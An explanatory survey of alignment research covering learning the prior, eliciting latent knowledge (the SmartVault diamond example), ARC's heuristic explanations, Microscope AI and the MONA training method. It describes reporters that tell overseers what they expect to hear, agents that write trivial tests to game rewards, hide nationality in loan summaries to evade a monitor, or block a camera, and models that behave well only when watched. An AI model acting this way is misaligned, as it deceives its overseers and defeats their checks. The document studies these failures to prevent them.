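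Whether this check catches a mistake depends on how far people look. Suppose the snow detector were mislabelled "thick pale coat". The connections would look right, since a coat detector should feed a husky detector, and the answers on D would still be correct. To find the mistake, someone would have to open up the detector and discover that it responds to white pixels in the lower half of the picture. A blind labeller would have left that kind of part as a black box, which saves a great deal of work but means people have to trust its label.

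Testing the part on more photographs helps only if some show pale coats without snow, or snow without pale coats. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since adopted a stricter rule for its own work, under which its researchers should never assume that two neurons are correlated just because their activity was correlated in 100 samples.

### Towards the network's own structure

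About a year after proposing the scheme, Christiano changed his mind about text that another model produces. In a comment quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he said that Z would have to "reflect something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", meaning the network a developer would get by training directly on D. That network's weights are a condensed version of the data, and Z only has to compete with the weights, so he expected Z to be roughly the same size as them.

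Christiano's main reservation was that this seemed very hard, and might even restate the original problem, because a competitive Z would probably look a lot like the weights of a network. For now, he assumed that people had plenty of time to study a Z of that size. If that worked, he expected it to be straightforward to handle limited time.

Irving came to a similar view in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), a set of notes with comments from Shah and Hubinger. He thought Z would probably just be the weights of a network that would produce statements on request. As he understood it, Christiano hoped that a debate or amplification could contain an exact "homomorphic image" of the structure the network uses, meaning a simpler copy that preserves the relationships in the original. Irving doubted that this was practical. He wanted a way to cut off questions that people couldn't resolve and admit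 uncertainty about them, and hoped that enough other questions would remain. *Notes on Learning the Prior* raises the possibility that the scheme would then become a version of Microscope AI, a proposal in which people study a trained network and use what they learn without ever running it on the task.

Christiano described the remaining difficulty to Filan in December 2021. Some models would be fairly easy to follow. Imagine one that stores facts, has rules for deriving new facts from old ones, and chooses whichever action it concludes will get its reward button pressed. Its developers could leave out the choice of action and train the same machinery to report its conclusions. A person who already knows the facts it had after nine steps has a much better chance of judging what it concludes at the tenth. (Christiano called this an unrealistic picture of how a neural network works.)

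The harder case is a model that represents the world in different terms from people. If it represents the world as atoms, it can easily find the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room. But if someone asks it for a plan that makes people happy, it may predict when a person would say that people are happy, and suggest a plan that puts happy people in front of the camera. A Z that mirrors this model needs a translation between the model's terms and human terms. Human labels alone can't provide that translation, because they only teach the model what people would say.

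ARC later looked for such translations by searching for the reason particular outputs of a model are correlated. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the simple case of picking out gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the simulation's grid. ARC believes everything in the example would apply equally to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory.

### Why Z is easier to use than to judge

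People can use a large Z without reading most of it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to spending a few hours on Wikipedia before answering each question. The prior is harder to judge because it is the probability that everything in Z is true, including passages nobody looked up.

This probability depends heavily on how the statements are related. Suppose Z contains 1,000 statements and a person considers each of them 99% likely.

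- If the statements are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.00004.
- If they are 1,000 ways of saying the same thing, it is 0.99.
- If 100 of them say, for each ticket in a raffle with 100 tickets, that this ticket will lose, it is 0, because one ticket has to win.

The person's judgements of the individual statements are the same in all three cases. Asking people only to compare two versions of Z, as Barnes suggested, doesn't avoid the difficulty, because even if the versions differ by a single statement, which one is better depends on how that statement fits with all the others.

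Irving replaced the long block of text with a network that produces statements, likely with a probability attached to each. People could question the network about its terms, asking separately what a husky is and what counts as fluffy. He found it at least plausible that people could judge the statements one at a time, but he did not see how to combine those judgements into a probability for all of Z.

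### From huskies to tomatoes

Irving illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf." Small changes turn "large" into "big", and "looks quite like a wolf" into "is closely related to wolves". After many more such changes, the sentence becomes "Tomatoes are usually red."

Suppose each sentence is 90% likely to be true. The four versions of the husky sentence are also about 90% likely to all be true, because if one is true, the others almost certainly are too. The tomato sentence has almost nothing to do with huskies, so adding it lowers the joint probability to about 81%. Someone who mistook all five sentences for independent claims would calculate 59%. With 100 versions of the husky sentence, the same mistake would give 0.003% instead of about 90%. A dishonest debater could therefore make a good Z look absurdly improbable by choosing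 statements that seem independent but aren't.

The sentences between one about huskies and one about tomatoes cause the deeper problem. Language models represent sentences as points in a continuous space, with a path between any two. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment in which Bowman and colleagues generated sentences along such paths. The sentences were almost always grammatical, and neighbouring ones often shared a topic and vocabulary. If Z behaves like this, two simple ways of calculating its probability won't work.

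One way to judge Z is to assume that each statement depends directly on only a few others, so that people could work through it one small neighbourhood at a time. But a short stretch of Z can contain tens or hundreds of sentences that all depend on one another. The other way is to sort the statements into separate topics, judge each topic once and multiply the results. But wherever people draw the line between two topics, some sentences near it will depend on both.

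Real networks can produce contradictory statements. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, one path went directly from a sentence saying "I can't do it" to one saying "I can do it". A Z that asserted both would have to contain a falsehood, so its prior would be zero. Attaching probabilities to the statements would avoid this, but it would make the joint calculation even harder.

### Why checking small groups can fail

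Irving considered a weaker assumption. Even if every statement depends on many others, the probability of Z might be computable from the joint probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some small number n. He called this the n-way assumption, and admitted he couldn't say how the calculation would work. The assumption holds with n equal to 2 for some kinds of quantity. For example, if the heights of everyone in a family follow a joint normal distribution, the distributions for every pair of relatives determine the distribution for the whole family.

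Shah thought an ordinary debate might estimate the probability of Z. For example, one debater puts it at 10⁻³⁰, which is 10⁻¹³ for the first half of the text times 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other says the second figure should be 10⁻¹¹, which makes the total 10⁻²⁴. They keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about one sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog". One of them then argues that this sentence is 99% likely and that nothing else in Z makes a material difference.

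Irving answered that this assumes n equals 2, because the judge considers only one or two statements at the end. Shah replied that the last question is about a sentence given all the rest of Z, so it might need a further debate in which the debaters quote from Z. Neither could say what that debate would look like, which Irving took as some evidence that no such debate exists, or at least that finding one would take work.

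*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the n-way assumption can't be literally true. The following variant of its example has two sets of three statements about a single roll.

| Statements about the roll | Each statement alone | Each pair together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

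In the first set, any two statements are both true only if the roll is 1, which also makes the third true. In the second set, each pair is true for a different number, so no number makes all three true. A judge who considers only one or two statements at a time can't tell the sets apart.

A dishonest debater could put the second set into Z and defend it by correctly pointing out that every pair has a probability of 1/4. Z should have a prior of zero, but the judge would hear only true figures, the same ones that support a consistent Z. In this case, an honest opponent can easily reply by showing the judge all three statements at once.

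Larger groups make that reply harder. For example, ten statements could each say that a different one of ten tossed coins came up heads, and an eleventh could say whether the number of heads is even or odd. Any ten of these statements have a joint probability of 1 in 1,024, whether the eleventh says "even" or "odd", but all 11 can be true only if it says "even". The same construction works for any number of coins, so no fixed group size would always be enough. The flaw in the coin example is still easy to explain because the 11 statements follow a simple pattern, but statements in a real Z could conflict without any pattern that can be explained briefly.

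*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests classifying the structures that make such tricks possible. Developers could then try to block arguments that use those structures, or prove that an honest debater always has a fairly simple reply.

### Inconsistencies spread across debates

A debater can also mislead the judge by exaggerating the probability of whatever is under discussion. Suppose Z has to say which month a certain flower blooms in. The debater defends a probability of 30% for May in one debate, 30% for June in another, and so on for every month. The total is 360%, but no single debate reveals the mistake. With only 12 months, an opponent could add up the figures, but Irving imagined a closed loop of statements far too long to fit into one debate. He thought that learning the prior would require something ordinary debate lacks, a way to sample statements from all around the loop, estimate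 the total and lower the probabilities if they were too high.

He found a more practical example in an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen argues that government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, meaning that producers respond strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. Irving was not sure the economics was right. But if it is, a model could recommend stimulus in one debate and a higher minimum wage in another without ever having to state whether supply is elastic.

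Hubinger suggested letting a debater point out how its opponent would have answered a different question. This would expose the contradiction between the two recommendations, since it can be stated in a few sentences. It would not help with an inconsistency spread over too many answers to summarise for a judge, so the suggestion depends on something very like the n-way assumption.

Shah expected that a sufficiently capable model would eventually find arguments that exploit any assumption that isn't strictly true. Irving disagreed, and compared the n-way assumption to rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers round numbers, but mathematicians can prove that the error in a stable calculation stays within a limit, so no one, however intelligent, can find inputs that exceed it. The n-way assumption could be safe in the same way if researchers understood how it fails and allowed enough margin.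 Irving also said he was not sure learning the prior would work at all.

In a later comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving said that the difficulty was hard to avoid and applied equally to tools that read a model's thoughts directly. If some of those thoughts are statistical, the tool will need a simplifying assumption to make them understandable to people. He saw two possible solutions. Probabilities calculated from small groups of statements might capture enough of what the model knows for the remainder to fall within the available safety margins. Nobody has yet shown how large that remainder would be for a realistic Z. Otherwise, developers would have to restrict the model to acting only on knowledge people can interpret, which would require a reliable way to find out what else it knows.

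## The view that the model can be trained to report what it knows

A background text that mirrors a whole network may be too much for anyone to judge. Developers can instead attach a second model that reads the predicting model's internal state, and train it to answer questions truthfully. This approach doesn't require people to judge a text or an argument. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first technical report, made this a research problem, known in the field as ELK.

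The report covers only questions that the person asking already understands and that have a clear answer, such as whether a diamond is in a room. The model may reach its answer through concepts no human has, and it doesn't have to explain those concepts.

### The diamond in the vault

The report's example is SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. A predictor in the system takes the camera's footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system runs the predictor on many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage gets the highest rating from people, or from a model that imitates their ratings.

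A plan that lets a thief take the diamond but puts a picture of it in front of the camera will get the same rating as a plan that stops the thief. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast what the camera will show without internally representing that something is blocking it. More cameras would make cheating harder, but the owner would have to keep improving them as the security system found new ways to fool them.

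Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is on cases people fully understand, for instance plans from a weak AI whose tampering attempts are easy to spot. The hope is that the reporter will then also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

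To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which others. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space. The person's might record only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. Training could produce either of two reporters.

- **The direct translator** finds the diamond's coordinates in the predictor's net and looks up which of the person's categories they fall under.
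- **The human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what the person would conclude from them.

The simulator is a form of the instrumental policy, so it gives the same answers as the translator wherever people know what happened, which includes every training question. If the labels contain no mistakes, training does not favour either reporter, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* the system might "just flip a coin". If training produces the simulator, the search for good plans will again favour tampering, because the simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would convince a person.

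ARC tests each remedy in a game between a builder, who proposes a way of training, and a breaker, who describes a case where it would fail. The case can be unlikely, as long as the model understands the question, knows the answer and gives a clearly different one. ARC doesn't define knowledge in the report and relies on cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew. ARC acknowledges that this method may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. A successful counterexample shows that a remedy isn't guaranteed to work, but it is little evidence of how often the remedy would fail on a real network.

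### Better training data

One group of proposals involves finding training questions that the human simulator would get wrong. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage using what only the operator knows. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer is penalized, but one that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, is not. That reporter would still miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human has discovered.

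The next proposal is to teach people such facts. AI assistants trained by debate or amplification could speed up science until people understood what the predictor understands. People could then label much harder cases. The report assumes for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and do as well as their abilities and resources allow.

Its objection is that teaching people what the predictor knows may take too much computing. The predictor acquired its concepts by gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, while people acquire concepts through arguments and experiments that they can follow. Nothing guarantees that people can reach the same knowledge this way with the same amount of computing. A future version of AlphaFold might take far less computing to train than a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that needs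 only a little more computing than training the unsafe system. If the assistants can't teach people everything within that limit, a reporter that simulates the best-informed people possible within it will score perfectly and still miss some attacks.

The report raises no other counterexample to debate and amplification, which surprised at least one reader. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (IDA is a name for amplification) describes expecting a fatal flaw and finding only that the methods "might need a lot of compute". According to the essay, a well-designed scheme would use enough compute for the reporter to keep up with the vault's AI, or would use debate to choose the vault's actions. The essay adds that someone guarding a diamond has little reason to care whether a neighbour's vault is cheaper. It includes a comic scene at a yacht party, where a vault owner admits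 that the diamond is gone and a friend recalls the owner saying that paying five times more for a vault based on debate was a waste of money.

The essay concedes that cost could matter a great deal when developers are racing each other. How much depends on the size of the cost gap, which the report does not estimate. Developers might be able to bear five times the cost, but not a million times. The report also allows that its counterexample would fail if someone could show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can.

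Debate has other problems too, but the report sets them all aside, though it cites work on one of them, obfuscated arguments. Christiano had already spent time on those problems, and had come to think that the most severe were the ones that remain even if debate and amplification work as intended.

Learning the prior avoids the objection about efficiency, at least in theory, because it searches directly for the change to people's concepts that most improves their predictions. The counterexample is that the best change may discard the concepts "diamond" and "robber", or keep the words but alter their meanings. People could then predict the footage very well without knowing whether the diamond was there.

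Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code that runs our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. We could watch ourselves walking around, but we would still have to find ourselves in the code. That might take a few years, instead of the tens of thousands it might have taken to work out the code unaided. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it, but they could not describe how people would recognise it for every possible predictor. They call this problem ontology identification, and could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

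### Penalties on dishonest reporters

If no dataset separates the two reporters, developers could add a penalty to the training loss based on how a reporter works internally. Since both reporters answer equally well, even a small difference in the penalty would determine which one training favours.

A penalty on complexity should favour honesty as long as an honest translator is simpler than a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, but its size is fixed. The translator only has to specify where each human concept is in the predictor, but it grows as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. If the predictor represents everything as physical fields, then counting the people in a room means translating fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, molecules into solid objects and solid objects into people. With enough such layers, the translator becomes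 more complex than the simulator.

**Computing time.** The simulator must reason its way from the footage to a conclusion. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, and this advantage might grow as predictors get larger. But it appears only if the training questions are hard enough. If people's conclusions are fairly easy to compute, the simulator's computing time stays constant as the predictor grows, while the translator has more to search through. Very hard questions don't automatically help either, because neither reporter could decode something like an encrypted message. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes this counterexample as leaving more hope than the earlier ones, since a carefully chosen dataset might still give the translator a large enough advantage.

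One refinement penalizes the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it has to wait for. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a screen that later rips. The predictor determines that the diamond is gone before it determines whether the camera will show the rip, so an honest reporter can answer sooner than a dishonest one. But a more careful robber might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it, so the dishonest reporter can answer first.

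People can also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many inputs. If two plans have nearly identical actions and footage but the tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator will report tampering only in that one, which looks suspicious. If the developer chooses the inputs at random, a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent across exponentially many situations it might face.

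The counterexample is a reporter that computes which answers will pass every check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. In practice, people also choose between consistent stories by preferring simple ones that have worked before. It is harder to say whether this kind of cheating takes less computing than honesty, and Christiano and colleagues call their own argument "very far from watertight".

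**Usefulness to another system.** The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new ideas in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, with most entries exploring ideas ARC had already considered. The largest group of winners proposed training the reporter to be useful to a second AI, which might have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. A simulator's answers reflect only what is on camera, so they should help the second AI less than true answers would.

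A dishonest reporter could make up the difference by hiding information in its phrasing, or by encoding it in its answers to questions people can't settle. Developers could allow only short answers and require them to be consistent with one another. The reporter might then encode information in its answers about details that observation leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Leaving out questions about the moon would not be enough, because the footage also leaves open whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter could use that answer in the same way. ARC gave these entries prizes because defeating them required a further pessimistic assumption about the world.

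Three more ideas from the contest and one from the original report met similar ends.

| Proposal | Why it should favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that jump when the world changes only slightly | A thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. Once it goes up between two frames, the simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", while the honest answer stays the same. | The predictor may store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change in its state but a large change in the world. |
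| Let the reporter read only a few parts of the predictor | The translator can read the parts that represent the diamond and ignore the footage. | Fewer parts may be enough to tell what a person will believe than to tell what is true. |
| Compress the predictor's state until nobody can reconstruct the footage | The facts survive, but the simulator loses the footage it needs. | The compressor can simulate the person itself and keep only that person's beliefs. |
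| Penalise reporters that would work with many predictors | The translator fits only one predictor, while the simulator needs only the footage. | The simulator can check whether it has the expected predictor and give nonsense answers if not. |

Many of these counterexamples work because imitating a person takes a limited amount of resources, while translation may not, so a dishonest reporter can use extra tricks and still need fewer resources than an honest one. The counterexamples therefore matter less for a predictor whose concepts are close to human ones. When the report came out, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

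### Looking for the reason behind an output

ARC's later work shifts the focus from the reporter's answers to the reasons for the predictor's forecasts. Normally the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because there will be a diamond in front of the lens. If a screen is showing a picture of one, the forecast is the same but the reason is different. The 2021 report had already suggested that distinguishing these cases would be enough. The system would not have to describe the screen, and could even attribute the picture to chance, as long as it did not report that everything was normal.

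A developer could collect cases known to be safe, find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in them, and check whether the same explanation accounts for each new forecast. If it doesn't, the system raises an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, and *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) presents it as a way to detect when a model uses a different mechanism from the one it used in training.

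To do this, a computer needs a definition of an explanation. Proofs are unrealistic for a large network, so ARC works with heuristic arguments, which are weaker. The estimate starts from the assumption that quantities are independent and is revised whenever somebody points out a connection. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described the idea as a way to generalise statistical independence.

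Pairs of primes that differ by 2 are a simple example. Around one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime in about one case in 191. But the two numbers are always both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to about one in 95. They are also less likely than two unrelated numbers to both be free of the factor 3, which lowers it to one in 127. Taking all larger primes into account gives about one in 145, which agrees well with actual counts. None of these steps proves anything, and the next consideration could overturn any of them, but together they explain why such pairs are about as common as they are.

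ARC hopes to do the same for neural networks. In 2025 and 2026 it concentrated on what it calls the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, describes the principle as a conjecture that whenever people can estimate a quantity by random sampling, an algorithm that exploits the system's structure can estimate it at least as well. ARC says much of what it now considers central does not appear in its earlier public accounts.

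An account of why a reporter is accurate would be useful even if it only matched the accuracy of sampling. A reporter that gives true answers only on inputs it classifies as training inputs would pass every test based on sampling, but a developer who knew why it was accurate could predict that its accuracy would disappear after release.

So far the results concern much simpler systems. *Competing with sampling* (2025) reported progress on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers. ARC has since announced fairly general methods for problems that involve averages of random products. *Heuristic explanations*, a 2025 survey entry, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time staff work on this research.

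Christiano came back to ARC as executive director in 2026 and explained the plan in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers would find explanations for a model's behaviour in training, predict from them how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to improve the training objective. The plan depends on two assumptions.

The first claim is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep ending up on one side of the table, physicists expect to find out why, and in almost every such case they eventually have. Christiano thinks this very likely holds for neural networks too. The second claim is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so gradient descent could produce both. He thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI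 makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding that out within six to 12 months.

David Matolcsi worked on this research at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he pointed out that some regularities have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is the former president's name. A method that accepts such brute facts might also accept "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to", and so miss a model that behaves well only while that suits its plans. One ARC researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid this difficulty, and also worried about false alarms in anomaly detection.

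Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now accepts brute facts only about the data a model receives, never about the model's own computation. Even the effect of losing a queen on a chess program's chance of winning would need an explanation. Among facts about the data, the method would favor simple ones. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny share of a network's parameters, whereas the fact that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. This answers Matolcsi's example in principle, but ARC has put off testing the answer until it can explain networks that work in purely computational settings, where the problem of outside data doesn't arise.

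### Whether honesty is the natural outcome

These methods would be unnecessary if ordinary training tended to produce honest reporters. Even Christiano and colleagues found that plausible at first sight. A predictor already has to work out what is happening, so the most natural way for it to answer a question may be to put that into words. The arguments from complexity and computing time both favour the translator as long as the model's concepts resemble ours, and the group thinks language models may mostly use human concepts.

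They also describe optimists who expect the problem to become serious eventually, but not soon. On this view, developers can train weaker models with methods such as debate, and those models can help solve the problem for stronger ones. Honest generalisation then only has to hold for models people can still supervise, which is a much weaker requirement.

Pessimists reply that the resemblance between models and people may not last. Researchers already find many computations inside language models that they can't interpret, and models could become stranger as they surpass people. That would make it harder to tell whether a model's words expressed its own beliefs or its prediction of what a person would say. Honest answers from today's models would then be weak evidence about later ones, since translating what a model knows into human terms could be easier than predicting a person's answer now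 but harder later.

By 2026 Christiano worried more broadly that capable models may come to pursue whatever behaviour training rewards, however developers set it up. Penalising such a model for misbehaviour teaches it to avoid the penalty, which it can do by behaving well or by not getting caught. A model with ambitious goals of its own could appear even better behaved, because it would act as its developers wanted in every test so that they would deploy it.

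Even so, *Returning to ARC* puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at only 20–30%. When a reader objected that current models already fail to do what people intend, Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. His estimate also covers methods that restrain a dishonest model without making it honest, so it does not show how likely models are to report truthfully.

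The disagreement is mostly about which reporter training will produce when two would score the same. Nobody can yet calculate this for a large network, and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* research agenda lists how training shapes generalisation as something researchers still need to understand.

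## The view that models should act only on what people understand

Developers who can't get an honest report of what a model knows could instead prevent the model from acting on that knowledge. Some researchers would study a trained network without ever letting it act. Others would let it act but train it to take only steps whose purpose the assessor can understand. Both approaches limit what the model can achieve, and the main objection is that less cautious rivals would not accept those limits.

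### Studying a network without running it

Microscope AI starts with a network that has learned only to predict. People examine its internals to learn what it has found in the data, then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. People who use an annotated network also rely on its labelled parts, but they still run the network on every new case. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) attributed the idea to Olah, who was then studying the internals of neural networks at OpenAI. Olah called the summary pretty accurate. He believes that agents trained by trial and error can cause a much wider range of accidents than models that only learn from data. Another reader of the summary thought the important safety feature was that the network doesn't model the effects of its own outputs, which rules out manipulation and deceit.

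That feature may be hard to guarantee. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) points out that a network able to answer "What is the best action for this agent here?" probably has to search for good actions, even if its developers trained it only to predict. The developers would need tools to detect such a search before it becomes dangerous.

People also have to be able to learn something from the network. Olah hopes that capable networks use concepts that people don't have yet but could learn with effort. He says that by studying image classifiers he learned "more than I ever needed to" about telling dog breeds apart. A full translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. Olah's colleague Gabriel Goh would accept a translation as faithful if it could replace the network without losing accuracy.

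Filan suggested the game of Go as a test. In a review about a year after the post, Filan wrote that strong, freely available Go programs had changed how people played the corners and reviewed their games. But players had learned these changes from the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge gained by looking inside the networks, and was unsure whether anyone had tried hard enough. This is a problem for Microscope AI because watching a network play requires running it to act.

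Even good microscopes would suit only some kinds of work. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes them as promising for a small number of important decisions, such as running a company or directing AI research, where having a person decide costs little. They would not help with fine motor control, or with routine decisions too numerous to pay people to make.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

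Process supervision lets the model act but scores each step of its work. Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022 in research on mathematical word problems. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring the steps is not enough. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Training normally gives an early step credit for rewards that arrive much later. The agent therefore learns steps that look good and lead to a high final score, even by a route the assessor would reject if they understood it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want.

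MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It keeps the scores for each step but stops later rewards from influencing earlier steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in situation sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ)],

where r is the reward, the sum runs over every later step j, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the assessor's judgement and maximises

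rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the assessor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The approval must not depend on what the action led to. Developers can split each recorded attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and train as usual.

For example, suppose an agent writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns a reward of 0.1 for correct tests and up to 1 for passing them. It could write ten trivial tests and pass them all, or ten varied tests and pass 60%. In ordinary training, the trivial tests lead to a total reward of 1.1 and the varied tests to 0.7, so training favours the trivial tests. With MONA, either set of tests earns 0.1 at the first step, so the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier.

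A MONA agent can still make long plans, but training reinforces a step only if it has an immediate benefit or the assessor can see why it will help later. If the agent has a well-founded hunch that an odd-looking step will help in a month, training does not reinforce acting on that hunch. The agent can still use intuition freely within a step whose result can be measured immediately.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent, when it chooses an action, has an incentive to influence its current situation and reward, but not later ones. The current reward includes the assessor's approval, so the agent still has a reason to mislead the assessor about the current step. They propose combining MONA with methods such as debate to address this. The theorem also does not guarantee good behaviour, because an agent could stumble on a harmful strategy in which every step happens to look good,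 or acquire bad goals from another part of its training.

### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards and approval.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests and then code, as in the example above. The researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, on an already sorted list, and then writing a program that returned its input unchanged. The ordinary agent earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

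The second environment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4, which is about what the MONA agent scored. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as "very low" relative to income, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". A monitor looking for references to nationality penalised both agents by less than 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers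 changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

The monitor may have contributed little to this. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that monitoring caused them.

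The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. Ordinary agents learned to block the camera, while MONA agents pushed in one box. MONA also trained an agent that initially always blocked the camera to stop doing so. Agents started blocking the camera again as the researchers let them optimise over more future steps.

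### The assessor's foresight

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a program that had access to the intended solution. Real assessors would have to judge steps without it. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this ideal approval with estimates from two simple trained models. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the difference served as the approval. The first two rows below come from data released by the original researchers, and the last is Heath's best run with a learned assessor.

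| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The fall from 99.9% to 11.9% is large, but Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might restore performance or bring the cheating back. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat.

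Developers could improve the approval by basing it on more knowledge than the assessor has, but that can bring back the cheating. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and its score became the approval for that summary. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in a tone that influenced the copy. Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem if the assessor consults a prediction market. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would forecast a high reward, and the assessor would approve the summary without knowing why. The researchers therefore usually prefer the assessor to predict how useful a step will be without watching what the agent does next.

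With such an assessor, the agent will miss some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it later proved brilliant. An assessor would have had no reason to approve it, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. A MONA agent can still do better than people. If the approval it receives is based on accurate estimates of how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, and with ideal approval it gives up no performance. The researchers consider monitoring sufficient for current systems and don't recommend MONA for them, but they think it may become necessary when people can no longer detect or correct every kind of cheating.

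### Whether restricted systems would lose to others

In the programming task, the MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs, so there was no real loss. In the loan task, it gave up information that predicted the correct decision. A lender willing to use nationality would have outperformed it, at least in this invented world, and Christiano's argument is about such competitors.

Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by running experiments on things it can easily measure. It would use up whatever it didn't measure, so its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out, its research would stall, and it would struggle with hiring and regulators. Christiano worries that people who rely on measurable substitutes for what they want will lose to AI systems that take the whole situation into account.

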